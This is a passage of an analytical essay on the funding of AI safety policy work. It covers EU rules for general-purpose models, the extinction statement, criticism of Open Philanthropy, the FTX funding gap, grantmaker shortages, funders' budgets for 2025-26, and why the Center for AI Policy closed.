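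The Future of Life Institute argued from 2021 that the law should cover such models directly. It could pay for a long campaign because Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars that year. Its early money therefore came mostly from outside Open Philanthropy.

European governments were considering how to regulate general-purpose AI before ChatGPT drew public attention to it. France proposed duties for developers of general-purpose AI in May 2022, while it was chairing the member states' negotiations. On 6 December, the member states agreed a common position that included such duties. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, too recently to have inspired the position. The European Parliament added more detailed rules in June 2023, and Parliament and the member states agreed the final version that December.

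Under the final law, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing a systemic risk, and its developer faces stricter requirements, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. Alstott had described 10^26 operations as several times more than anyone had yet used, so a rule at that level would apply only to future models, while a rule at 10^25 could cover some that companies were already selling. The EU also required developers to reduce the risks they found, whereas the American order had mainly required them to provide information.

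The timing is consistent with early advocacy having helped, but it doesn't prove that it did. Other people, including the officials negotiating the Commission's draft, could see the gap in it. European companies that built on American models had a commercial reason to want the duties placed on the models' developers, regardless of their views on extinction risk. By the spring of 2023, it is hard to imagine the Parliament passing an AI law that ignored ChatGPT.

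Early work may have mattered most in the last weeks of the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly out of concern for Europe's own AI companies. France had moved away from the approach it had proposed eighteen months before. But the idea had by then been in the text for more than a year, so opponents had to remove or weaken something that many negotiators already accepted. If the Future of Life Institute helped to put it there, it achieved more than a campaign begun after ChatGPT easily could have. Without the institute, the EU would probably still have regulated general-purpose models, perhaps with weaker duties for the largest.

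The same group's open letter of March 2023 achieved less of what it asked for, since no leading developer paused its training.

### The statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Berger lists the statement first among the achievements of Open Philanthropy's AI grantees that year.

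The group barely counts as an early one, since it began work in 2022 and Open Philanthropy gave it about $5 million in general support that November, the month ChatGPT was released. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, was already an established machine-learning researcher, which must have helped when he asked others to sign. The new organisation produced one of the best-known documents in the debate in less than a year. This was possible because a statement needs good wording and willing signatories, not the years of relationship-building that lobbying a legislature may take.

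The statement's effect is less certain. The press soon repeated its language, and KTVZ's account of AI's arrival at the White House quotes the phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" as an industry warning. The statement also made the subject more respectable, because anyone who called extinction a fringe concern now had to explain the signatures. But several of those who signed were already warning the public, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most eminent scientists, who had left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers.

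The statement also deserves little credit for Britain's summit, even though Sunak announced it only eight days later. Governments don't usually plan international meetings in a week, and he had met the heads of the three AI companies before the statement came out. Without the Center for AI Safety, the same people would probably have issued similar warnings separately or signed someone else's letter, but policymakers would have lacked one short text that competing companies and independent scientists all supported. Providing that text was a real contribution, though no government rule can be traced to it.

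### The charge of undue influence

Politico's reporting in 2023 treated the groundwork as a scandal. Lazzaro, following Politico's October article, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Critics saw a conflict of interest in a funder with ties to AI companies paying people who advised on AI law. They also feared that talk of distant catastrophes would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict technology firms. Politico's December article on RAND extended the story from Congress to the White House.

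The concern about ties was reasonable. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021, and Matheny sat on the trust that helps oversee the company. An outsider could not easily separate the funder's concern about AI from its founder's financial interest. In 2025, two years after the articles appeared, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

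The executive order gives less support to the claim of distraction, because it dealt with civil rights, privacy and workers as well as frontier models, and it's not clear that section 4 displaced anything. Cruz made a different accusation, that the order would protect established AI companies from competition. The 10^26 threshold is evidence against that, since it covered no model then in existence and would have reached the companies with the largest budgets first.

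Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's figures, which cover all subjects and not only AI. Open Philanthropy's two gifts to RAND, by comparison, came to $16 million. Part of the objection, however, was that the philanthropic money was hard to see. Lobbyists have to register and disclose their clients, but few people outside Washington would know that a senator's adviser was there on a fellowship.

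Berger replied mildly in March 2024. He called the curiosity understandable and said it was good that people were asking hard questions of everyone in the debate, including Open Philanthropy. He wanted more funders to take part. He also said the organisation's grantees and staff "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about how likely catastrophe is, what form it might take and what to do about it.

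That answers the suggestion that Open Philanthropy was telling its grantees what to say, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about power, because a funder can shape a debate by choosing which questions people have time to study. Researchers may disagree about catastrophic risk, for example, even though they are all studying it. Campos and Schiff cite a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", which they attribute partly to the shared intellectual habits of its early members. If they are right, a second or third funder from the same circle would make the field look more independent but add little variety.

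Dependence on one funder made the groundwork easier to attack. CSET, RAND and Horizon were separate institutions with different jobs, but a reporter who looked into the finances of one would soon find the others. Matheny made the connections even easier to see, because he had founded CSET, served in the White House, taken over RAND and joined Horizon's board. The network was effective in 2023 mainly because its members knew and trusted one another, but those close ties also made it look like a conspiracy when somebody drew it as a diagram.

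A broader set of donors would not have silenced all the critics. Cruz opposed the policy itself and would also have criticized an order that RAND had written with government money. There is also no sign that the reports about funding led to the repeal of Biden's order. Trump revoked it along with many others on his first day back in office, and very likely would have done so even if Open Philanthropy had never existed. The damage was probably slower and harder to measure, as congressional offices became warier of accepting fellows and experts had to explain their funding before anyone would discuss their ideas.

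Early money from one source had built policy groups' capacity, but it had also created a need for money from elsewhere. A group that already had enough money from Open Philanthropy might still have gained from a later grant by an unconnected donor, because that donor could offer independence, which Open Philanthropy could not provide however much it gave.

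## Whether money was scarce once attention arrived

Many good projects needed money when politicians began to pay attention in 2023, but one large reason was unrelated to ChatGPT. The staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned on 10 November 2022, twenty days before ChatGPT's release. They wrote in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

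### The loss of the Future Fund

The Future Fund had opened only that February. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion, and had awarded $160 million by 1 September (Fortune, 2022). AI and pandemics were among its main causes.

By Open Philanthropy's logarithmic rule, the fund's collapse more than doubled the value of the next dollar, and it would have done so even if no politician had heard of ChatGPT. By the same rule, money saved for pandemic preparedness also became more valuable, because that field lost the same funder in the same month, although nothing like ChatGPT revived political interest in it.

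But the doubling exaggerates the benefit of waiting, because it comes from a revised forecast, and Berger calls the original prediction very wrong in hindsight. The predicted money was never going to arrive, so gifts made in 2021 were also worth more than donors thought at the time. Many donors also had less to give by the end of 2022. Open Philanthropy's assets had halved, mainly because Meta's share price fell, and a donor whose savings shrank as much needed each dollar to do twice as much good to match what an earlier gift would have done.

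The way Open Philanthropy rationed its grants is better evidence that money had become scarce. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky described the method in January 2023 (Karnofsky, 2023, *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*). Staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made to reduce catastrophic risks over the previous 18 months, added some from FTX-linked funders, and divided the list into tiers. They then compared the cost of funding each tier with what they could spend if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. About 40 per cent of Open Philanthropy's past grantmaking, by value, would have met the new standard outright, and another 30 per cent would have met it only under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best single estimate was 55 per cent, which meant that nearly half the money had gone to work Open Philanthropy would no longer fund, although he did not think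 those grants had been bad.

He blamed the higher standard partly on growth in the number of people working in these fields. FTX had probably added to that growth, since some of its grantees had made plans based on promises it never kept. It left behind unfinished projects as well as a funding gap, which suited donors who had money in early 2023 because someone else had already paid for the risky first stage.

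For planning purposes, Karnofsky also assumed that the number of good projects would grow faster than Open Philanthropy's capital over the next few years. If he was right, a dollar would keep gaining value for some time after the window opened, so even a donor still waiting in January 2023 had a reason to hold some money back.

### A funder short of staff

Open Philanthropy had trouble spending the money it had. By 2022 each catastrophic-risk staff member was responsible, on average, for at least three and a half times as much money as in 2019. In 2023 it focused mainly on hiring, and its catastrophic-risk grants hardly rose.

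Berger estimated that the number of good projects was growing by about 50 per cent a year. At that rate, a funder that could pay for all of them one year would have to turn away a third the next on the same budget. Berger thought the growth might be slowing, so the real shortfall was probably smaller. Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its catastrophic-risk spending over the next few years, but only if it could do so without lowering the standard it had raised after FTX.

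Technical research on AI safety suffered most visibly. In 2024, Open Philanthropy looked outside for a senior specialist to run these grants and failed to find one. Berger says its spending on technical research was too low that year, partly because of this difficulty. The other reason he gives is that disappointment with earlier technical grants left the funder slow to notice that better AI models had made the research more productive. No one on staff was clearly responsible for AI information security, such as protecting models from theft, even though Open Philanthropy had recognised its importance early. An outside donor who understood computer security could have found projects there without competing with the largest funder.

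### What a large foundation left for others

Zvi Mowshowitz advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants in 2021, before ChatGPT, and again in 2024, and compared the two rounds in *The Big Nonprofits Post*. In 2021 he saw few great opportunities and had enough money for every good use he found. In 2024 he had more than twice as many applications, their quality was consistently higher, and almost every applicant wanted to expand.

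His comparison supports waiting more directly than any calculation from FTX's collapse, though it is one adviser's impression of one fund. It also can't separate the effect of political attention from the effects of other changes in those three years: FTX was gone, Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from some kinds of work, and groups that earlier donors had started were now large enough to use more money.

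In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2025), Benjamin Todd, who also advised the fund in its 2024 round, listed the gaps. Good Ventures had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, groups linked to the rationality community (an intellectual movement centred on the website LessWrong), outreach to high-school students, and work on whether AI systems might be conscious. More than 20 think tanks outside the United States also had difficulty, because many did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation.

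Todd guessed that groups in these categories could apply to funders holding only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as other groups to get a grant. A crude use of the logarithmic rule would have predicted a factor of four. His estimate may be lower than that because the remaining funders concentrated on the neglected groups, or because some of those groups had weaker projects.

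Todd's figure is easy to misuse in the argument about timing because it compares two kinds of grant in the same year. A donor deciding whether to wait needs to compare what the same dollar would do in two different years. A donor in 2019 could also have looked for projects that Open Philanthropy had missed.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, was one of the groups that lost support. Open Philanthropy had supported it in June 2023, and in July 2024 recommended a final grant of $423,500 for AI safety policy, which Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) lists as an "exit grant". Four months later, the Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. A donor with spare money and Republican contacts could have kept such work going just as it became more useful. The funding gap had nothing to do with how much money Good Ventures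 had.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund initially planned to give $5 million to $15 million. It gave more than $19 million because the applications were strong, but funding gaps remained. It gave $250,000 to SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Todd would have been happy to see it get $1 million. The Center for AI Safety received $1.1 million and its political arm $1.6 million, and Todd thought they could use more. By then, neither was getting money from Open Philanthropy.

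Lobbying was another opening for individual donors, because tax law makes it hard for a foundation like Good Ventures to fund it, and such a foundation cannot give to political campaigns. In 2025, after the Center for AI Policy had failed to raise enough money to continue, individual donors discussed which other advocacy groups needed help. The AI Policy Network, the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety's political arm and PauseAI US were all seeking money, as was Encode, despite grants from other funders. Americans for Responsible Innovation needed it less, because Open Philanthropy had made large grants to both its charity and its 501(c)(4). A group's legal form was therefore only a rough guide to whether it was short of money. One adviser thought gifts to politicians and political committees could do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s, which would make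 lobbying a second choice for donors who could give to either.

### How long small gaps stayed open

Large funders also tend to miss small or urgent grants. Todd suggested that individuals look for organisations needing less than $250,000, give them their first funding, and refer the promising ones to Open Philanthropy. This requires time and good contacts more than a fortune.

Some of these shortages were brief, as at the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects. The fund had raised its standard for grants twice after November 2022, and by the summer of 2023 it was paying out more each month than it received. It appealed to donors, and Open Philanthropy offered two dollars for every dollar they gave. By 13 September, within weeks of the appeal, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. Linch (2023), writing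 for the fund, no longer considered it very short of money for the following six months.

The result was good for the donors who responded, but less good than the match made it look. Open Philanthropy explained in *EA Funds organisational update* that it would probably have spent the matching money on other grants in the same area. Donors were therefore partly choosing where Open Philanthropy's money went, and their donations brought in less new money than the total implied.

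The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, three years after its urgent appeal for donations, because its managers decided to step back. The fund still had money, and they had to decide what to do with it (*Closing the LTFF*). Its successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, began with a full-time team (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*).

### Money, grantmakers or people to hire

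By 2026 Coefficient Giving was describing the whole field in similar terms. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance team, predicted that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million, and perhaps more than $100 million, in their first year. If Coefficient made one fewer hire, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

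The writer Scott Alexander was puzzled by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's quick grants. The fund hired temporary advisers, sometimes including him, who spent a month or two reviewing applications and then directed millions of dollars. He named five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He reasoned that Coefficient should have been able to do the same if choosing grants was that easy, and that the fund's quick grants were perhaps doing harm if it was hard.

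Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good one might still lack money. It might want donors other than Coefficient, whose money was the easiest to get. Its next project might be worthwhile but fall below Coefficient's standard. Or it might have found new uses for money since its last grant that Coefficient had not yet had time to review. His team also spent much of its time finding founders for organisations that did not yet exist, which takes far longer than judging an application.

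Four of Alexander's five organisations had been on Todd's list about a year and a half earlier. Either their funding gaps had never closed, or they had grown and found new uses for money. Growth probably explains part of this, because another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

Some readers doubted that grantmakers were scarce. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that there were about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers for each. He thought one grantmaker could handle more than that, especially when many grants were renewals. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the more relevant number was how many people could work in the field if someone funded them. That number is much harder to estimate and depends on how good a project has to be to deserve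 funding.

This dispute affects which donors could gain by waiting. A shortage of grantmakers helps donors who can judge projects alone, or who trust a friend's judgement and act quickly. It helps donors who hand their money to an adviser much less, because that money also has to wait for a grantmaker. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* adds that donors give more readily when someone is available to find and check projects, so a lack of grantmakers can also keep money out of the field.

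Organisations with money had trouble hiring too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts and documents on the subject, found plenty of programmes that trained young technical researchers but too few senior people to mentor them. Programmes for policy staff were less well developed. This is a problem for late donors, because a donation can fund a vacancy at a policy group in a day, but an experienced person to fill it may have to come from another one. Coefficient now encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries. Some of the new money will therefore raise pay, which may attract people from outside the field but will also make existing work more expensive.

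### The ten foundations and other new donors

The largest public promise of new money in 2023 came from outside the AI safety field. On 1 November, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, as part of initiatives from Vice President Kamala Harris (White House, 2023, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives*). The ten included Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Omidyar and Open Society (Cino and Perkins, 2023, *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation*). The sum was about four times what Open Philanthropy committed to technical AI safety research in all of 2024.

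Little of this money was likely to reach groups working on catastrophic risk. The foundations wanted to reduce AI's harms and promote its responsible use, according to Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, and the White House emphasised workers, consumers and historically marginalised people. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* described the purpose as equity, democracy and human rights, and noted that members had already begun making grants. Work on discrimination and surveillance became noticeably less neglected that week, but work on extinction risk remained almost as neglected as before.

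MacArthur had already funded work on AI's social effects for several years, and Sears, who directs its technology programme, expected its grants for AI governance to keep growing. He cited the spread of chatbots, the executive order and technology companies' heavy spending on lobbying, and thought the next three to five years would be decisive. The foundation had therefore done some groundwork and then gave more when governments began to act, a middle course that people debating whether to give early or late tend to overlook.

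Companies also paid for some research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, runs an AI Safety Fund. In one round, the fund chose from over 100 proposals and supported tests of what AI systems can do in areas such as cyberattacks and large-scale harm (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). SecureBio was among the recipients. These grants may have freed other donors' money for policy, but they paid for technical work, not lobbying.

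### More money by late 2026, but for what?

The sums grew quickly in 2026. The table gives the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimates from that summer. Many are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice where one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | 13 |
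| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | 2 |

These seven funders expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, 3.3 times as much as in 2025. Under the logarithmic rule, a donor who held money back for that year would have broken even only if the field had become 3.3 times better at using it, or if investment gains had made up the difference. The OpenAI Foundation's two staff were on course to give away $125 million each, compared with about $14 million for each of Coefficient's 70. Muehlhauser's worry about grantmakers was therefore reasonable, even if he was also advertising jobs.

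The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported many of the groups on Todd's list, expected to give slightly less than before. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar process, more than made up the difference, but some of its first money came from Jaan Tallinn, who also finances the older fund. Funding from sources independent of Coefficient was growing, though much of the growth came from an AI company's foundation. A group that campaigns against AI companies would have reason to hesitate to accept that money if it were offered.

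Coefficient Giving's grants for technical research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, after it published a detailed call for proposals and simplified its approval process (Coefficient Giving). Its wider total, which adds security and fieldbuilding, roughly doubled over the same period. If that total includes all the technical grants, the rest grew by only about 60 per cent. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million across this wider set, slightly more than in all of 2025.

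Coefficient's policy grants are harder to add up. The bulletin's $400 million counts only public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, so it doesn't cover the same things as that wider total for 2025, $351 million, and the difference of about $50 million isn't a reliable estimate of policy spending that year. Individual grants do show growth. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which had barely begun publishing when Biden signed his executive order, received $11.5 million over two years in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. An earlier grant from Open Philanthropy was for $828,049. Open Philanthropy also gave $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which does policy research and education about AI.

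Policy researchers could also apply for grants through open competitions. Open Philanthropy's governance team issued its first call for proposals in 2024. Coefficient Giving's later *Request for Proposals* invited individuals and organisations anywhere in the world to apply by January 2026. By then, a donor who had saved money for ordinary policy research was competing with a well-staffed funder looking for the same projects. Lobbying groups, and groups that didn't want Coefficient's money, still needed other donors more.

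Even so, Coefficient had no separate team for American AI policy until the summer of 2026. On 9 July it announced that the team's leader would be Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy supported early on (Coefficient Giving, 2026, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*). Watney thought many of the institutions AI policy needed did not yet exist, and he was still hiring people to help create them less than four months before the midterm elections.

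## What became of advocacy groups founded after ChatGPT

Donors who had given away all their money by 2022 could not fund the advocacy groups that started in 2023. If waiting to give was useful anywhere, it should have been for these groups, because nobody could have funded them earlier. Some of them became effective within about a year. The Center for AI Policy, which set out explicitly to use the policy window, ran out of money in under two years.

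### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023. When it introduced itself publicly that August, it said it wanted Congress to pass a meaningful law in "this policy window", unlike groups that were developing ideas and building influence for later. It told policymakers openly that it was worried about extinction. Its first money came from private donors and from Lightspeed Grants, which Jaan Tallinn partly financed, and it was already asking for more.

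The Center's main product was a model bill. The early version would have created a federal authority to license advanced AI systems, monitor hardware and shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. It would also have made developers strictly liable for extreme harms, so they would have to pay for the damage even if nobody could prove carelessness. The Center published its first full edition in April 2024 and revised the bill a year later to appeal to Republicans. In the second version, private auditors would examine the most advanced systems, and a small government office could block a release if it found an audit inadequate.

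Few people in Washington were doing this kind of drafting. Jason Green-Lowe, a former product-safety lawyer, joined the Center to write legislation and later became its director. In May 2025 he pointed out that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had not yet turned their one-page framework from September 2023 into a bill. Mitt Romney and three other senators produced a bill eight months after their two-page outline, but it covered only the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

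Building the organisation took longer than writing the bill. The group made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023, and much of the original volunteer team left shortly afterwards. Green-Lowe wrote the legislation, managed the staff and, until October 2024, wrote every funding application. The team averaged about six people and reached its full size of ten in January 2025, nineteen months after the launch.

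Those six or so people held 406 meetings with congressional staff and hosted 20 events. Green-Lowe says the Center met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. At that rate, 406 meetings over nearly two years would cover about 50 offices, so the Center probably knew a small part of Congress fairly well and hardly knew the rest.

Congressional offices accepted the Center's edits to three draft bills. The edits were the kind that give a safety office more power, keep its officials financially independent, or assign a new duty to an agency able to carry it out. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because doing so would break Washington's conventions, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed, though that Congress passed very little legislation. The Center also endorsed about a dozen bills and was the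 only listed supporter of one that would have spent $5 million on developing customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA.

All this cost donors roughly $2 million, or about $4,900 per meeting and $670,000 per accepted edit if the Center's other work is given no value. The cost per edit is an unfair way to judge a group that was preparing for a crisis. Green-Lowe did not expect to pass the model bill in any particular year. He thought Congress had been ready to act in the spring of 2023, when prominent people in AI were warning of disaster, and that safety advocates had "wasted" the opportunity because they had neither a concrete policy nor a network to promote one. The Center's purpose was to be ready for the next opportunity.

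In 2024 some donors wrote the Center six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to recruit a new employee but only one hour to raise a year's salary for that person. In 2025 the Center's funding fell by more than half. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, and by May it had $150,000 left. It then appealed to the public, which Green-Lowe later described as a last resort, and by June it had stopped work. When the next policy window came a year later, members of Congress were proposing federal testing of advanced AI and a compulsory kill switch. The Center had worked out a bill on both subjects but no longer had any staff.

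### Why donors turned it down

The Center's former staff have offered three explanations for its closure: its own mistakes, funders' excessively high standards for advocacy, and a bias towards research.

The Center hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its early members disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. One of them, Thomas Larsen, the first chief executive, left in the spring of 2024. He had found political change harder than he expected, and he thought the Center could not become powerful enough in the time left before superintelligence. He was also better suited to research and forecasting than to lobbying. He went on to work at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025),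 the project was due to receive about $2 million, more than the Center needed for a year. Some readers of the Center's appeal suspected that donors had backed it mainly because they trusted Larsen. If so, the Center lost its reputation with donors when he left.

Open Philanthropy told the Center that it respected the Center's policy work but doubted its political skills, and that its lobbying record, though better than expected, was not good enough. It set an especially high standard for 501(c)(4)s because few donors could or would support them. It also said that several good advocacy groups now existed and that there wasn't enough money for them all. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, likewise praised the Center's work but had found better uses for the money. The Center had been unusual in 2023, but by 2025 it was competing with other new groups.

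Funders also feared that advocacy could backfire. A clumsy campaign might turn AI safety into a partisan cause, persuade Congress to pass a flawed law that it would be slow to repeal, or use up the little time that congressional staff have for the subject. The Center answered the first worry by courting both parties. Its staff argued that AI would become partisan anyway, and that a bill could include an expiry date to limit the damage from a bad rule. These answers were reasonable, but they depended on political judgement, which Open Philanthropy doubted the Center had. A government-relations specialist who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal also thought press coverage linking advocates to their funders could have made prominent donors nervous.

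Green-Lowe complained that funders eventually told him other groups achieved more for the money, but couldn't or wouldn't say which results they were comparing. He had previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants knew in advance how many points each result would earn. One AI safety grantmaker replied that groups can game targets, since a lobbying group judged on its number of meetings could book hundreds with junior staff who have no influence. This is a fair objection to counting meetings, but it doesn't explain why a funder couldn't roughly describe what a successful lobbying group would have done with $2 million.

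An individual donor who considered rescuing the Center had to judge what the large funders' rejections implied. Large funders often have private information and seldom publish criticism, so a group they have all rejected is more likely than most to have a hidden fault. The strength of that evidence depends on whether they judged the group independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of applicants are weak, and that each funder rejects 90 per cent of the weak ones and half of the good ones. One rejection raises the chance that a group is weak to 44 per cent. Eight independent rejections, the number of funders Green-Lowe lists, raise it to 98 per cent. But if all eight funders relied on the same few people in Washington, their rejections are little more evidence than one. Some funders told the Center that they had heard unfavourable opinions from third parties, and an adviser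 to the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to deferring mainly to people in Washington.

The Center's own weaknesses probably explain most of its failure to raise money, because some of the same funders were supporting other advocacy groups. Those weaknesses were fatal because the standard for advocacy groups was high. A research group with a good product and a troubled first year might have found a funder for its second.

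### Three researchers for every advocate

The claim that there is a bias towards research depends on two estimates, both from people who had worked at the Center. Its director made the first in 2025, using the websites of organisations that work on American AI policy and, to a lesser extent, LinkedIn. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The count took him a few hours and relied largely on job titles. He did not publish the organisations' names, partly to protect those that preferred not to advertise their interest in AI safety.

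Given his definitions, "roughly three" is a fair summary of the ratio, even after some obvious adjustments. He left out his own ten employees, who were about to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. He also left out the 22 staff of the research group Epoch AI, and adding them as researchers brings it back up to 3.4. When he allowed for the time that researchers spend talking to officials, he got about 2.8.

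The ratio's weak point is how it distinguishes researchers from advocates. RAND's Jeff Alstott would count as a researcher by job title, yet he proposed detailed rules to a Senate subcommittee and reportedly helped draft Biden's executive order. A former Center employee's estimate of closer to five to one relied on the same distinction. The figure's meaning has also changed as people have repeated it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives 3.6 as the ratio for AI safety in the United States, although the original count excluded everyone doing technical safety research.

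A former Center employee made the other estimate, that less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. Based on publicly listed grants, the share appeared to be below 2 per cent. He thought the true share was higher because some gifts are private, and he was 90 per cent confident that it was between 1 and 15 per cent. Someone who knew the field's finances suggested 2.5 per cent. If total spending is perhaps $800 million a year, which is itself a guess, advocacy would receive $20 million a year.

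This can be checked against the staff count. The Center's last budget came to $160,000 per employee. At that rate, 56 advocates would cost about $9 million a year, or 1 per cent of $800 million. Experienced lobbyists cost more, and some groups also buy advertising, so 2 or 3 per cent is believable. But that figure covers only direct lobbying and similar work by 501(c)(4)s, leaving out much of what charities do to persuade the public, while the $800 million includes technical research. Advocates made up a larger share, about 22 per cent, of the staff counted within American AI policy.

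The share also varied by funder. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $772,000 for the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, $516,000 for Encode and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project. Together these were about 5 per cent of the $34.3 million total. Adding $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, which mainly runs opinion polls, raises the share to nearly 10 per cent.

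Neither estimate shows that the balance is wrong. The Center's director argued that it must be wrong, because policy research helps only if somebody uses it. He drew a comparison with a building site, where a surveyor is valuable to a thousand carpenters but nearly useless to one. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to legislators.

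A formula makes the disagreement clearer. Let A be the number of advocates, R the number of researchers, and V their influence on policy:

V = A^a × R^(1−a).

If advocates and researchers cost the same to employ, a funder gets the most influence when advocates' share of the total staff equals *a*. The existing 22 per cent is right only if *a* is about 0.22, and the director evidently thought *a* was well above a half. Nobody has measured *a*, and it probably changes over time, since a field with no workable proposals needs researchers first. Research can also be useful in several places at once. A good paper on licensing can help advocates in London, Sacramento and Washington, whereas a meeting with a Senate aide influences one office.

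*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* offers some evidence that *a* is high now. In 2023, industry met with the European Commission about AI seven times as often as civil society did. Fewer than 1 per cent of 1,534 written submissions to a UN dialogue on AI explicitly mentioned existential risk. Policymakers don't hear much about existential risk, but that doesn't mean they would act if they did.

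To explain why funders preferred research, the Center's director looked at the careers of the people who choose AI safety grants at five funders. He counted the equivalent of 19 people with a background in research and 5 with experience of political advocacy, again almost four to one. These backgrounds may have shaped the preference, since people tend to trust work they understand. The figures are also compatible with honest disagreement, because someone who believes research matters more is more likely to have become a researcher. Open Philanthropy hired a political specialist in April 2025, shortly after it rejected the Center, which suggests it also saw a lack of political experience.

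### The groups that lasted

Other new groups had much better results, some without larger budgets. The table shows what is publicly known about five of them. Its funding column is incomplete because many gifts to 501(c)(4)s are private.

| Group | Started | Funding on record | Record by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | June 2023 | About $2M in all | 406 meetings, three edits accepted; closed |
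| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | $3M over two years to its charity, from Open Philanthropy | Large lobbying team; campaigned against the ban on state laws |
| AI Policy Institute | August 2023 | $1.6M recommended in 2025 by the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Widely used polls on AI risk |
| PauseAI US | 2023–24 | $88,900 for its founder's campaign in 2023 | Over 15 local groups, over 100 meetings |
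| Secure AI Project | Around the end of 2024 | $520,000 in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Sponsored SB 53; worked on the RAISE Act |

Americans for Responsible Innovation began with an advantage that money alone could not buy, because its president, Brad Carson, was a former member of Congress who had also held senior posts at the Pentagon. The group worked on AI's present harms as well as catastrophic risks, so it had something to discuss with almost any office. It also backed moderate measures, such as more money for the government's standards agency. The Center for AI Policy endorsed such measures too, but tried to limit the time they took from its push for compulsory rules. Open Philanthropy had a high standard for funding, but its support for Carson's group shows that it was willing to fund lobbying.

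The AI Policy Institute needed less time because a poll takes only weeks. One of its surveys found two and a half times as many voters for SB 1047 as against it, and another found that 56 per cent wanted AI progress slowed significantly. Polls like these make it somewhat easier for a nervous legislator to support a bill. However, the answers depend on how the pollster describes the bill, and Governor Newsom was not persuaded. A polling group can be useful almost at once, but each further poll on the same question probably adds less.

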